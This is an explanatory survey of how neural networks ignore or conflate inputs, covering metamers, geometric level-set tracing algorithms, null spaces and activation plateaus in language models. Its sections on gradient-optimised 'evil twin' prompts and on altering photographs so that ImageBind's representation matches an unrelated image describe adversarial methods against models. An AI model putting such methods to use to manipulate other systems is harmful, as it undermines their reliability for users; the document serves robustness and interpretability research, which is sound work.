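Adding constraints does not guarantee a recognisable image. Matching all 1,000 output scores of four classifiers still leaves at least 146,528 null directions in a 224-by-224 colour image. Groups of standard vision transformers gave metamers that looked unnatural and were hard to recognise. Groups of adversarially trained ones gave natural-looking metamers, but other models often misclassified them. Transformers may therefore share invariances that other kinds of network lack, which combining several transformers would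 not remove. Lukas and colleagues describe the convolutional metamers as more human-like, but they measured recognition only with other models. Models are a reasonable substitute for human judges given the earlier agreement between the two, though that agreement was on metamers of single networks.

### Metamers of graphs

A graph neural network works on nodes and the links between them. In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper with features recording which words it contains, and the model predicts the paper's topic. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* kept the links fixed and optimised random features to match the first layer's representation of the original ones. If a node has d features and the Jacobian of the representation with respect to those features has rank r, the node's set of metamers (different inputs with the same representation) locally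 has d − r dimensions.

The experiments covered six architectures and five datasets. The table shows some of the results. Similarity is the cosine between the original and synthetic features, where 100% means they point in the same direction. Agreement is the share of nodes whose predicted label is unchanged.

| Network | Dataset | Similarity of features | Agreement of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Cora | 11.4% | 96.4% |
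| GCN | PubMed | 22.2% | 99.9% |
| GIN | Squirrel | 2.3% | 90.9% |
| Graphormer | Squirrel | 46.3% | 82.8% |

Networks with more units in the hidden layer were less invariant, as the formula predicts when the extra units raise r. Adversarial training, a smoother activation function, and connections that skip layers also reduced invariance. Matching deeper layers gave features less similar to the originals.

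It is harder to say whether this invariance is excessive, because no person judged the synthetic features and a low cosine similarity does not show that the correct topic has changed. The invariances also seem less specific to one architecture than those of vision models. Networks trained on metamers made for various architectures reached about 71% to 78% accuracy on real PubMed data, compared with 76% to 78% for networks trained on the original features. The synthetic features must therefore contain much of the evidence that other architectures can use to identify topics.

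A second experiment kept the features and optimised the links. The resulting graphs were almost identical to the originals by the chosen measure of structure, yet only about 80% of the labels matched. The paper suggests that structural metamers do not exist for the two networks tested, but a failed search cannot prove this. The measure is based on the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a way of comparing graphs that treats some different graphs as the same. Standard graph networks can't distinguish those graphs either, as the paper notes, so the measure would count a structural metamer of that kind as a copy of the original.

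### Giving one image the representation of another

A search can also start from a real photograph. Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, studied ImageBind, a model that represents images, text and other data in a shared space. Its vision transformer converts a 224-by-224 colour image into 1,024 numbers. The researchers took one photograph, chose an unrelated one as the target, and minimised the matching loss

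½‖Φ(x₀ + Δx) − Φ₀‖²,

where x₀ is the first photograph and Δx is the change. The search took from about 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the step size. The altered photograph looked the same as before, but its representation was almost identical to the target's. To display the pixel differences, the researchers multiplied them by 50. ImageBind then assigned the altered photograph to the target's category, with no change to the classifier.

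Each result shows both oversensitivity and excessive invariance. The original and altered photographs look alike but have different representations, while the altered photograph and the target look different but have nearly the same representation.

Linear algebra explains why such a small change can be enough. To first order, the change has to satisfy

JΔx = Φ₀ − Φ(x₀),

which is 1,024 equations in 150,528 unknowns. There are usually many solutions, and some are small if the Jacobian has large singular values in the right directions. The gradient of the matching loss is also a combination of the Jacobian's rows, so a gradient step never moves in a direction that is null at the current point. The search changes only what affects the representation and leaves most of the starting image in place. When the starting image is noise, the same process can leave much of the noise.

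Salman and colleagues found that the representation changed about 100 times faster along the directions their search chose than along random ones, and about 10,000 times faster than along null directions. They reported similar matches in several other vision transformers and with every image they tried, but gave no success rate for a defined sample. They concluded that such models are unsuitable for critical applications. The experiment shows that similar representations do not guarantee similar content, but judging whether the models are suitable for most critical applications would also require evidence about how often such matches occur without a deliberate search.

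These matches can't replace metamers that start from noise. Feather and colleagues found that, for some models, vulnerability to such small, targeted changes did not predict whether people could recognise the models' metamers.

### Different prompts with nearly the same effect

For a language model, the output to match is a probability distribution over possible replies. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, compared an original prompt p* with another prompt p by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

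KL = E[log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)],

where the average is over replies d that the model generates from p*. The divergence is zero only if the two prompts give every reply the same probability.

The researchers generated 100 replies to each original prompt and looked for another prompt that made those replies as likely as possible. Their algorithm uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a selection of them, and keeps the one that helps most. As a comparison, they gave GPT-4 the same 100 replies and asked it to guess the prompt. The best version of their search started from GPT-4's guess. These are some of the results for Vicuna-7B, an open model:

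| Original prompt | KL for GPT-4's guess | KL for the optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| Create a data model for a driver on a car-sharing platform | 15.9 | 1.6 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | 19.4 | 3.7 |

GPT-4's guess for the first prompt was a sensible question about how new stars form. The optimised prompt was mostly gibberish but included "of stars efect". Across 100 prompts, the optimised version was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time.

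The match is close but not exact. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that replies to the original prompt are, on geometric average, about 80 times as likely under that prompt as under the optimised one. For a 100-token reply, this is a difference of about 4% in the probability of each token. GPT-4's guess has a divergence of 16.3, which is a difference of about 18% per token for the same length.

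Unlike the late-layer metamers of standard vision networks, these prompts often worked on other models. GPT-4 rated how faithfully each model's reply answered the original prompt, and gave the top rating to 75 of 100 replies from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku, all now old models. The prompts may have worked partly because they kept meaningful words, such as "stars" or "aerate soil", from the readable text where the search started.

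Both the readable words and the gibberish in optimised prompts affect the model's output. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown text, the output distribution generally changed more for optimised prompts than for natural ones.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found more varied results by deleting tokens and trying thousands of replacements. Their main experiment used 208 optimised prompts of ten tokens each for Pythia-6.9B, another open model. They counted a change as harmless only if the model's most likely continuation, about eight tokens on average, stayed exactly the same. This standard differs from KL divergence because the continuation can stay the same while its probability falls.

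The researchers could shorten 73% of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens each. The last token was almost never removable, and it usually connected naturally with the first word of the continuation. Of the tokens that remained after pruning, 76% had at least one harmless replacement among the 10,000 most common tokens. Some were fillers with hundreds of unrelated substitutes, and others were keywords with a few related ones, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Deleting a filler still changed the continuation, so fillers did have a function.

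Natural prompts gave similar results. The researchers could shorten more than 99% of them, removing 61% of their tokens on average, without changing the model's continuation. The optimised prompts therefore seem to exploit how the model ordinarily processes text, including its heavy dependence on the last token.

### One point at a time

Each successful run returns one point of a level set. In the example with the hidden representation (9, 16), the level set consists of four separate lines, where x₁ is 3 or −3, x₂ is 4 or −4, and x₃ can take any value. A search that ends at (3, 4, 7) does not show that x₃ could be any other number or that the other three lines exist.

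More runs produce more matching inputs but do not show how typical those inputs are, because optimisation does not draw them at random from the level set. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their metamers may be an uneven sample. If 300 runs all end in images that look like noise, the investigator has 300 examples of what the network ignores, but no estimate of how much of the level set looks like noise.

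Finding separate inputs that match also does not show whether the level set connects them. The inputs (3, 4, 7) and (−3, 4, 7) have the same hidden representation and the same output, 25. An investigator can move between them around the cylinder without changing the output, but every path between them changes the hidden representation, because x₁ has to pass through values whose square is not 9. The endpoints are the same in both cases, so the investigator has to follow the level set to tell whether it connects them.

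## Tracing the set of inputs that share an output

Geometric critics argue that researchers should follow a level set instead of collecting separate points on it or straight lines that touch it. The inputs near a photograph that a classifier doesn't distinguish form a curved surface, and researchers can follow it by recomputing the null directions after each short step. The network's derivatives determine which moves are possible, so they don't have to think of the right edit in advance. A path along which the output stays constant also shows that its two ends are connected within the level set.

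### Curves of zero length

Benfenati and Marta supplied the theory behind this approach. They describe a network as a chain of spaces, M₀ → M₁ → … → Mₙ, where M₀ contains the inputs, Mₙ contains the outputs and the spaces between them contain the hidden representations. Each arrow is a layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a constant and applies an activation function. They choose a measure of length on the outputs, usually ordinary distance, and carry it back to the inputs with the pullback metric. The pullback length of a curve γ through the input space is

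length(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖J(γ(s)) γ′(s)‖ ds,

which is the distance that the output travels while the input moves along γ. In the first section's example, f = x₁² + x₂², the half-circle from (3, 4, 0) to (−3, −4, 0) has a pullback length of zero, despite being about 15.7 units long. The straight line from (3, 4, 0) to (6, 8, 0) is only 5 units long but has a pullback length of 75.

A null curve is a curve whose pullback length is zero, and two inputs are equivalent if a null curve joins them. Benfenati and Marta prove that the resulting equivalence classes are the connected parts of the level sets. The output has zero speed all along a null curve, so it cannot change. Conversely, if the output stays constant along a curve, its speed is zero, so the curve's pullback length is zero.

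Under their assumptions, every input belongs to exactly one class, and all classes are smooth surfaces of the same dimension. Apart from the axis, the classes of x₁² + x₂² are nested cylinders. Shrinking each cylinder to a point leaves a one-dimensional space, the line of possible radii. In general, the remaining space has as many dimensions as the set of outputs the network can produce.

The theory requires every layer to be differentiable and every activation function to have a differentiable inverse. The S-shaped sigmoid meets this condition, but the common ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, does not. Each weight matrix must also have full rank. Benfenati and Marta defend this assumption by arguing that training almost never produces a matrix with less than full rank. But a full-rank matrix can still have singular values too small for a computer to distinguish from zero.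 *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* extends the theory to ReLU units and to convolutional, residual and recurrent networks.

Benfenati and colleagues apply the theory to transformers, arguing that transformer components are smooth. But their definition of a layer also requires an invertible activation function, and GELU, one of the components they list, is not invertible because it falls slightly before it rises, so two different inputs can give the same value. The method still works locally wherever the Jacobian has full rank, but the stated assumptions do not imply that the whole input space divides into uniform classes.

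### From the theory to an algorithm

Benfenati and Marta (2021), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II*, turned the theory into an algorithm called SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class). The first version handled only classes that are curves, where each point has a single null direction. Software may return either v or −v as that direction, which could make the path double back, so the algorithm compares each direction with the previous one and reverses it if necessary.

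Classes with more dimensions are much harder to cover. For a network that sorts 28-by-28 images of digits into ten categories, *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* gives the dimension of each class as 784 − 10 = 774. (If the outputs are probabilities, which must add to 1, only nine can vary freely and the dimension is 775.) Building a grid by following every null direction from every new point would produce 2⁷⁷⁴⁰ points after ten rounds, so the paper proposes a random walk instead. It estimates the chance of visiting the same image twice at about 0.06%. The walk is therefore efficient at finding new points, but 1,000 steps are still little more than one per dimension.

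The version for transformers works as follows:

1. Choose the network, the starting input p₀ and the number of steps.
2. At the current input pₖ, compute the Jacobian J and the pullback metric JᵀJ.
3. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of JᵀJ.
4. Pick at random an eigenvector v with an eigenvalue of zero.
5. Set the step size to δ = 1/√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue.
6. Move to pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + δv, and repeat from the second line.
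7. After the last step, move the result to the nearest allowed input.

The step size is set so that a step in the most sensitive direction would change the output by about 1, to first order. If the outputs are probabilities, this is a sizeable change, since two lists of probabilities can never be more than about 1.4 apart. Even in a null direction, curvature causes some drift. On the cylinder, the largest eigenvalue at (3, 4, 0) is 100, so the default step is 0.1, which raises the output from 25 to 25.01. The errors accumulate because a straight step around a cylinder always ends outside it. After 1,000 such steps, the output would be about 33.5. Shorter steps reduce the drift but need more steps to cover the same distance, a trade-off that Benfenati and colleagues acknowledge.

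The computation needed for each step grows with the cube of the number of input coordinates because of the eigenvalue calculation. Going from a 28-by-28 digit to a 224-by-224 colour image multiplies the number of coordinates by 192 and this computation by about 7 million. Much of this work is avoidable. A network with ten outputs has only ten gradients at each point, and subtracting a random vector's projection onto the space they span leaves a null direction without diagonalising a huge matrix.

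A companion algorithm, SiMExp (Singular Metric Exploration), picks an eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue and doubles the step size, so that it moves from one class to another. Benfenati and Marta suggest combining the two algorithms. If a classifier gives an input a probability of 0.92, for example, the combination could map the surrounding region where the probability stays between 0.90 and 0.94.

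A path may also leave the range of possible inputs, for example by giving a pixel a brightness of 257 on a scale from 0 to 255. The algorithm can stop at the edge or move the point back inside, but Benfenati and Marta show that moving it back can give a poor approximation of the class. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the cylinder example must lie between −4.5 and 4.5. The nearest allowed point to (5, 0, 0) is (4.5, 0, 0), where the output is 20.25 instead of 25. The limits also cut the cylinder into four separate strips, so inputs that belong to one class in theory may have no path between them that stays within both the class and the limits.

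### SiMEC on digits and sentences

Benfenati and colleagues tested SiMEC on a small, four-layer vision transformer for MNIST digits. The algorithm changed the embeddings of the image patches, not the pixels. Over a sample of 100 images, 1,000 steps took 339 seconds on average. For BERT, a much larger language model, 1,000 steps on one sentence took nearly two hours.

The researchers compared SiMEC with a random method of their own. The random method keeps changing an image in a partly random direction while the label stays the same, and reverses when the label changes. In 339 seconds it produced up to 36,000 images, but it tended to end in images of a single shade or pure noise. After the researchers removed images with a colour variance below 0.01, an average of 19 remained, while all 1,000 of SiMEC's images passed the same filter.

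By this count SiMEC was about 50 times as productive, but the count is weak evidence of how well it traces a class. The filter removes flat images but lets through noise, which has high variance, so an image that passes isn't necessarily meaningful. The count also doesn't measure how far SiMEC's outputs drifted over 1,000 steps. Successive SiMEC images differ by one short step, so the 1,000 images are far from independent. The researchers built the baseline themselves because they found no established method to compare with. The searches used to make metamers would have been a harder test.

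To show people what the new embeddings represent, the researchers limited their values to the range found in real data and decoded them into images or words. Neither step is exact, so a decoded input can fall outside the class even if the embedding was inside it. When they replaced words in eight sentences with decoded alternatives, a hate-speech classifier sometimes changed its label. However, the probability of the original label stayed roughly constant after SiMEC and was higher than after SiMExp, so the two algorithms differed as intended.

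They also used the eigenvalues as an attribution map, scoring each word by the largest eigenvalue for its embedding. They tested this on a dataset in which people had marked the words that justified their judgement of a sentence. The map's average similarity to those marks was 0.707, compared with 0.700 for the best competing method, a very small difference given standard deviations of about 0.3.

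### Walking towards a chosen image

A random walk is unlikely to reach any particular image. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) instead presents Level Set Traversal, an algorithm that moves from a source image, such as a goose, towards a target image of something else, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the classifier's confidence in "goose" high.

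Let Δ be the difference between the target and the current image, and g the gradient of the loss for the source category. The algorithm removes the part of Δ that lies along the gradient,

Δ⊥ = Δ − g(g · Δ)/‖g‖²,

and moves a fraction of the way along what is left. It then adds a small step that raises the confidence again, to make up for curvature. If the confidence falls too far below its starting value, the algorithm stops.

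On the cylinder, a walk from (3, 4, 0) towards (6, 8, 7) has Δ = (3, 4, 7). The gradient points along (6, 8, 0), so the projection removes (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 7). The walk ends at (3, 4, 7), where the output is still 25, although the output at the target is 100. This endpoint is clearly different from the target in three dimensions, but in a photograph with 150,528 coordinates, removing one direction from each step can leave a picture that looks just like the target.

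Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the algorithm on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets for each. They tested a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (DeiT-S), each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. In the table, visual difference is the LPIPS score between the endpoint and the target; identical images score 0. The remaining columns show average confidence in the source category.

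| Model | Visual difference from target | Source image | Straight line to endpoint | Triangle between source and two endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.057 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, standard | 0.024 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.219 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

The standard ResNet-50 therefore classified every image along the path as a goose with almost full confidence, including the final image, which people would call a terrier. This is strong evidence of excessive invariance across a continuous range of images, not only at the two ends.

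The straight-line results were surprising because the algorithm's own route can bend. A set is star-shaped if it contains a central point from which a straight line to any other point stays inside the set. Balasubramanian and colleagues found such lines from source images to endpoints for arbitrary targets, and concluded that the region of high confidence contains a star-like structure with very many arms. They did not show that the whole region is star-shaped. The arms end abruptly, as confidence drops quickly just past each endpoint. For the standard ResNet-50, confidence was also much lower between the arms, as the triangle column shows.

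The researchers offer a partial explanation for networks with ReLU units. Such a network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and is linear within each, so a given output has a constant gradient in each region. If a straight line crosses n regions, the directions perpendicular to all n gradients typically form a space of d − n dimensions, where d is the number of inputs. With 150,528 inputs, a line can cross thousands of regions and still leave many directions that the network ignores in all of them.

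Curvature makes a null direction unreliable over long distances, as the geometric critics argue, but some well-chosen straight lines, such as these arms, stay in the region all the way from an image of a goose to one of a terrier. Finding those lines still required repeated corrections. When the researchers drew straight lines between ordinary images and adversarial examples that the model placed in the same category, the median confidence over 1,000 pairs fell almost to zero along the way. Many of these pairs therefore have no straight connection within the region, though they may still be connected by a curved path.

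Adversarial training raised the average confidence within the triangles for ResNet-50 but lowered it for DeiT-S. Balasubramanian and colleagues take the ResNet-50 result as evidence that adversarial training makes excessive invariance worse. In both networks, the endpoints were also further from their targets after adversarial training.

Level Set Traversal preserves less than SiMEC tries to, because it only keeps the confidence in one category above a threshold. That confidence can rise, and the other probabilities can change. For the standard DeiT-S, confidence was higher along the line than at the source. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* criticises Level Set Traversal for assuming ordinary distance between images, which can be misleading if realistic images lie on a curved surface. Both algorithms rely on the same local derivatives as a gradient map,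 but they recompute them after every step.

### What the first layer discards

For some networks, part of the level set is available exactly, without any walking. Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, define the null space of a network f as every direction v for which

f(x + av) = f(x) for all inputs x and all numbers a.

For x₁² + x₂², the null space is the x₃ axis. If a network begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix, any direction that the matrix maps to zero belongs to the null space, because moving the input in that direction doesn't change what later layers receive. A single singular value decomposition of the matrix finds all such directions. Li and Short trained a network on MNIST whose first layer reduces 784 pixels to 32 numbers, which leaves a null space of 752 dimensions.

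This let them hide one picture inside another. They took the part of a "7" that lies in the null space and added a faint version of the part of a "2" that the network uses. The result looked like a 7, but the network labelled it a 2 with 99.9% confidence. The method also worked on clothing, letters and CIFAR-10 photographs. In one example, a picture of trousers hid a faint shirt, and the network labelled the combined picture a shirt with 86.4% confidence, the same confidence it gave the faint shirt alone.

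Retraining could change which directions this network ignores but not reduce their number below 752, because a layer with 32 units can't preserve more than 32 dimensions. A wider first layer could preserve all 784. Convolutional networks usually have no null space of this kind either. A single 3-by-3 filter without padding typically discards 108 of a digit's 784 dimensions, but a layer applies several filters and loses only the directions that all of them discard. An important exception is the vision transformers in which Liu and colleagues counted discarded patch dimensions. The method also misses every invariance that depends on the input, such as movement around the cylinder.

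### Rotations and other continuous transformations

Bradshaw (2026), in *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, goes beyond adding a fixed pattern to an input and extends the idea to data with symmetries, such as molecules that can be rotated. The transformations must form a continuous family, which excludes mirror flips on their own. Bradshaw distinguishes the stabilizer, the transformations that leave the output unchanged for every input, from the null fiber, those that leave it unchanged for one particular input. The two are the same for a null space in Li and Short's sense, but the stabilizer is much smaller for most models and symmetries.

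Rotations in space form a three-dimensional family. If a model has one output, then at a typical input a two-dimensional set of rotations leaves that output unchanged, whatever the model has learned. As with null directions, this follows from counting dimensions. Each additional output removes a dimension, so a model with ten outputs may have no continuous set of rotations that leaves them all unchanged.

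To find such a rotation, Bradshaw takes a step in a null direction and then corrects it with Newton's method, which divides the remaining error by the gradient to estimate how far to move back. The same correction would fix SiMEC's drift. From (3, 4, 0), a unit step around the cylinder leads to (2.2, 4.6, 0), where the output is 26. One correction brings the output to 25.0096, and a second brings it within a millionth of 25. The procedure takes about ten runs of the model for one transformation of one input.

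Bradshaw tested the algorithm on a four-layer network that predicts the energy needed to separate a molecule into its atoms. For one molecule, the algorithm found a rotation of 189° that changed the prediction by only about 10⁻¹⁰ electronvolts. The best of 10,000 random rotations changed it by 0.19 electronvolts. The true energy does not depend on a molecule's orientation, so a good model would give the same prediction for every rotation. Bradshaw deliberately used a network without this property, and its null fibers contain the few rotations that happen to leave its prediction unchanged. These rotations typically changed the prediction of a second network, trained in the same way from a different random start, by about 400 electronvolts.

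In another experiment, Bradshaw painted MNIST digits on a sphere and applied transformations that stretch some areas and shrink others. For each of 200 digits, a search found a strong distortion that did not change the classifier's label. The accuracy of a separate classifier, trained on undistorted digits, fell from 99.5% to 54% on the distorted ones. The search preserved only the label, which is a much weaker requirement than preserving the output.

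### A singular value decomposition for nonlinear functions

The singular value decomposition of a matrix gives its null space in one step, and that null space is the same for every input. *An SVD-like Decomposition of Bounded-Input Bounded-Output Functions* (2024) develops a similar decomposition for nonlinear functions, intended for control theory.

 

Brown, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) show in *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* that most common networks have a nonlinear singular value decomposition, f = UΣv. Here U is a matrix that rotates or reflects the outputs, Σ is a diagonal matrix of gains, and v is a nonlinear function that turns n inputs into m + n numbers, where m is the number of outputs. No two inputs give the same v(x), and v(x) has the same norm as x.

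The proof requires f(0) = 0 and a limit on how large the output can be relative to the input. Measuring inputs and outputs from a reference point satisfies the first condition. Feedforward and convolutional networks meet the second if their inputs are bounded. Transformers also need a fixed input length and a fixed attention mask, the rule for which tokens can use information from which others.

The construction in the proof is simple. Up to the order of the outputs, it amounts to

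v(x) = (f₁(x)/σ₁, …, fₘ(x)/σₘ, c(x)x),

where the σs are the gains and c(x) scales the copy of the input so that the total length is right. Σ uses the first m numbers and ignores the rest. Inputs that agree on the first m numbers therefore have the same output, and together they form the entire level set, including any disconnected parts.

This description is exact, but it doesn't supply the members of the set. For x₁² + x₂² on a bounded region with a gain of 20, v(3, 4, 0) is about (1.25, 2.90, 3.87, 0). Keeping 1.25 and replacing the other three numbers with (0, 0, 4.84) doesn't change Σ. But the simplest inverse maps the result to the input (0, 0, 5), where the output is 0 instead of 25. No input has those four numbers as its v(x), so the inverse returns a point outside the level set. Brown and colleagues warn about this problem and, as an alternative, train networks with an explicit version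 of the decomposition and a learned inverse. Training encourages the required properties but does not guarantee them.

They also estimate the decomposition for networks treated as black boxes. Sampling data recovered about 64% of the gains' size, and adding a gradient search raised this to about 96% or 97%. The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose largest images contain 3,072 numbers, so although the theory covers transformers, it has not been tested at the scale of current language models.

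## How far from an input a local measurement holds

People who use a gradient to judge what a network ignores, or who test a small ball around an input, often assume that the result also holds further away, because they usually care about larger changes. An auditor, for example, may want to know whether a network ignores a new background or a different name, which are large changes in pixels or embeddings. Supporters of the geometric methods deny that one local measurement holds that far from the input. Several groups have measured how far it does hold, in image networks and inside language models.

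### Where the linear prediction fails

Let Φ(x) be the representation of an input x, u a direction of length 1, and η the distance moved along it. If Φ is smooth,

Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x) = ηJu + (η²/2)H[u, u] + terms in η³ and higher powers.

The first term is the linear prediction from the Jacobian J. H[u, u] contains the second derivatives along u, which give the rate at which the slope itself changes. The second term becomes as large as the first when

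η = 2‖Ju‖ / ‖H[u, u]‖.

The prediction therefore fails sooner where curvature is large, as *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) points out. It also fails sooner where the predicted response is weak, which matters more in a search for invariances. For x₁² + x₂² at (3, 4, 0), moving a distance η straight away from the axis gives 25 + 10η + η², so the linear and quadratic terms are equal at η = 10. In the null direction (−4, 3, 0)/5, the linear term is zero, so the formula gives a distance of 0. In relative terms, the linear prediction is least reliable in the directions that a gradient method would report as ignored.

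Second derivatives don't always help. Within each flat-sided region of a ReLU network's input space, H is zero, so the formula sets no limit on η. The prediction is exact up to the region's boundary but can fail just beyond it, and derivatives of any order at x can't be used to find how far away that boundary is.

Two functions can have the same pullback metric at every input and still differ in which distant inputs they map to the same output. For example, the function that returns t and the function that returns the point (cos t, sin t) on a circle have the same metric everywhere, so a short step from any t has the same pullback length under both. But the circle function returns to the same output whenever t increases by 2π, while the other function never repeats an output.

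An exact linear description of a network at one input doesn't show how the network behaves at other inputs either. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, used a linear map to reproduce a language model's output for a given text with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, but each text needs its own map. Similarly, 3x equals x² at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 12 instead of 16.

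### How image encoders respond at different distances

Szymkowiak and colleagues measured where the linear prediction fails in image encoders. They divided the squared distance that the representation actually moves by the squared distance that the Jacobian predicts, after averaging each over random directions:

r_η(x) = E‖Φ(x + ηu) − Φ(x)‖² / (η² E‖Ju‖²).

A ratio of 1 means that the representation moves as far as predicted, above 1 that it moves further, and below 1 that it moves less. The ratio always approaches 1 as η approaches zero, provided the Jacobian exists and is not zero. An experiment can show how large η can get while the ratio stays near 1, and how the ratio changes beyond that point.

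For the cylinder function at (3, 4, 0), the ratio is 1 + 0.016η², which gives 1.016 at η = 1 and 2.6 at η = 10. The ratio has no linear term in η because the errors for u and −u cancel at that order. In a random sample, these errors would cancel only roughly, and the remainder could make the prediction seem to fail at too small an η. The researchers avoided this by testing every direction together with its opposite.

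The experiment used 64 ImageNet photographs and 17 distances from 0.01 to 100, averaging over 2,048 directions for each photograph and distance. On a 224-by-224 image, a random change of size 100 alters a typical pixel value by about a quarter of its range. The encoders included convolutional networks and vision transformers, and three were untrained copies with random weights.

As η increased, the ratio for every trained encoder stayed near 1, then rose to a peak and fell. At intermediate distances, the representation therefore moved further than the Jacobian predicted. The ratio can fall without the representation moving back towards its starting point, because the predicted squared distance keeps growing in proportion to η². If the representation stops moving, each doubling of η divides the ratio by four.

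None of the three untrained encoders had a comparable peak. In two of them the ratio kept rising up to the largest distance, and in the third it stayed near 1 before falling. Szymkowiak and colleagues also followed three networks through training on CIFAR-10. The peak appeared early and then largely persisted, for both training and held-out images.

A network trained on randomly shuffled labels memorised most of them, reaching 89.5% accuracy on its training images but only chance level (10.6%) on test images. It had no comparable peak, and neither did a network trained on images of pure noise. With real labels, blurring the test images mostly enlarged the peak, and blurring the training images shrank it. The distance over which a local measurement holds therefore depends on the images as well as the architecture.

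Adversarial training moved the peak 10 to 30 times further out, mainly by cutting the locally predicted response about 2,000-fold. The ratio uses squared distances, so a tiny random step moves the representation about 45 times less than before. Stronger adversarial training also raised the peak. A gradient would correctly show that such a network barely responds to small random changes, but it would underestimate the response at the distance of the peak by more than it does for a standard network.

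These results concern only the size of the response, averaged over random directions. A representation could move the predicted distance in a different direction, and the ratio would still be 1. The average can also hide individual directions where the prediction fails. At η = 1 the cylinder function's ratio is 1.016, yet along (−4, 3, 0)/5 the predicted change is 0 and the actual change is 1. Szymkowiak and colleagues add that large random changes may leave the data manifold, that they have not established what causes the peak, and that they tested only image classification.

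Local measurements can still reflect a model's broader abilities. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) compared 21 vision encoders on compositional binding, the ability to represent how the elements of a scene fit together as well as which elements are present. Sensitivity computed from the Jacobian reliably tracked this ability, while standard statistics on the overall arrangement of representations had almost no correlation with it. This is good evidence for using Jacobians to compare encoders, but it does not show that a Jacobian can predict how one encoder will respond to a particular large change.

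### Activation plateaus and stable regions

Researchers can make similar measurements on a language model's internal activations, which they can change by any amount. Most language models keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to this list. Researchers can alter the list at an early layer, run the remaining layers normally, and measure how much the final result changes.

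Heimersheim and Mendel (*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, 2024) rotated real activations in random directions while keeping their length constant. GPT-2's output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, then changed quickly. The flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

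Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured where the plateau ends by moving from one real activation towards another in small steps. The two activations were about 40 apart on average, and the output changed fastest at a distance of about 21 from the start. When they moved towards random targets at a similar distance, the output changed fastest at about 26.

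In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer and moved in a straight line between them. They measured

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

where F runs the rest of the model on the first prompt and α goes from 0 to 1. If the model responded linearly, d would rise in a straight line. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", d stayed almost flat, jumped, and became flat again. For two sentences that differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust", the curve was close to a straight line.

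Janiak and colleagues concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, where the output hardly changes, separated by narrow boundaries. They tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages. The output jumped more sharply at the boundaries in larger models and as training progressed, while in untrained models it changed almost linearly. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

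A stable region is much larger than a region in which the network is exactly linear. On a typical path between two prompts, the output made one large jump, but hundreds or thousands of internal units switched between positive and negative. Most of these switches had little visible effect, so the distance to the nearest switch is a poor guide to where the model's behaviour changes.

The researchers also suggest, on weaker evidence, that stable regions correspond to differences in meaning. Among the random pairs, those with the gentlest curves had the same last token, and those with the steepest curves had different last tokens. The experiment altered only the last token's activation after a single layer, when that activation probably still depends heavily on the token itself, so the boundaries may partly separate tokens rather than meanings.

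Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, looked for the source of the jumps in GPT-2 Large. Each successive layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary between them. Holding constant the outputs of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, removed the plateaus. Holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The MLP Jacobians were small on the plateaus and suddenly large at the boundary. A Jacobian computed at the original activation therefore does not predict the jump, but recomputing it at each step along the path would detect it.

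A local measurement can underestimate or overestimate how much the output changes further from the input. The S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is nearly flat at x = −6, and extrapolating its slope there over the next 12 units gives a rise of 0.03, but the output rises by 0.995. At x = 0, where the curve is steepest, extrapolating over the same distance gives a rise of 3, but the output rises by only 0.5 because the curve levels off, as in the earlier examples of saturation.

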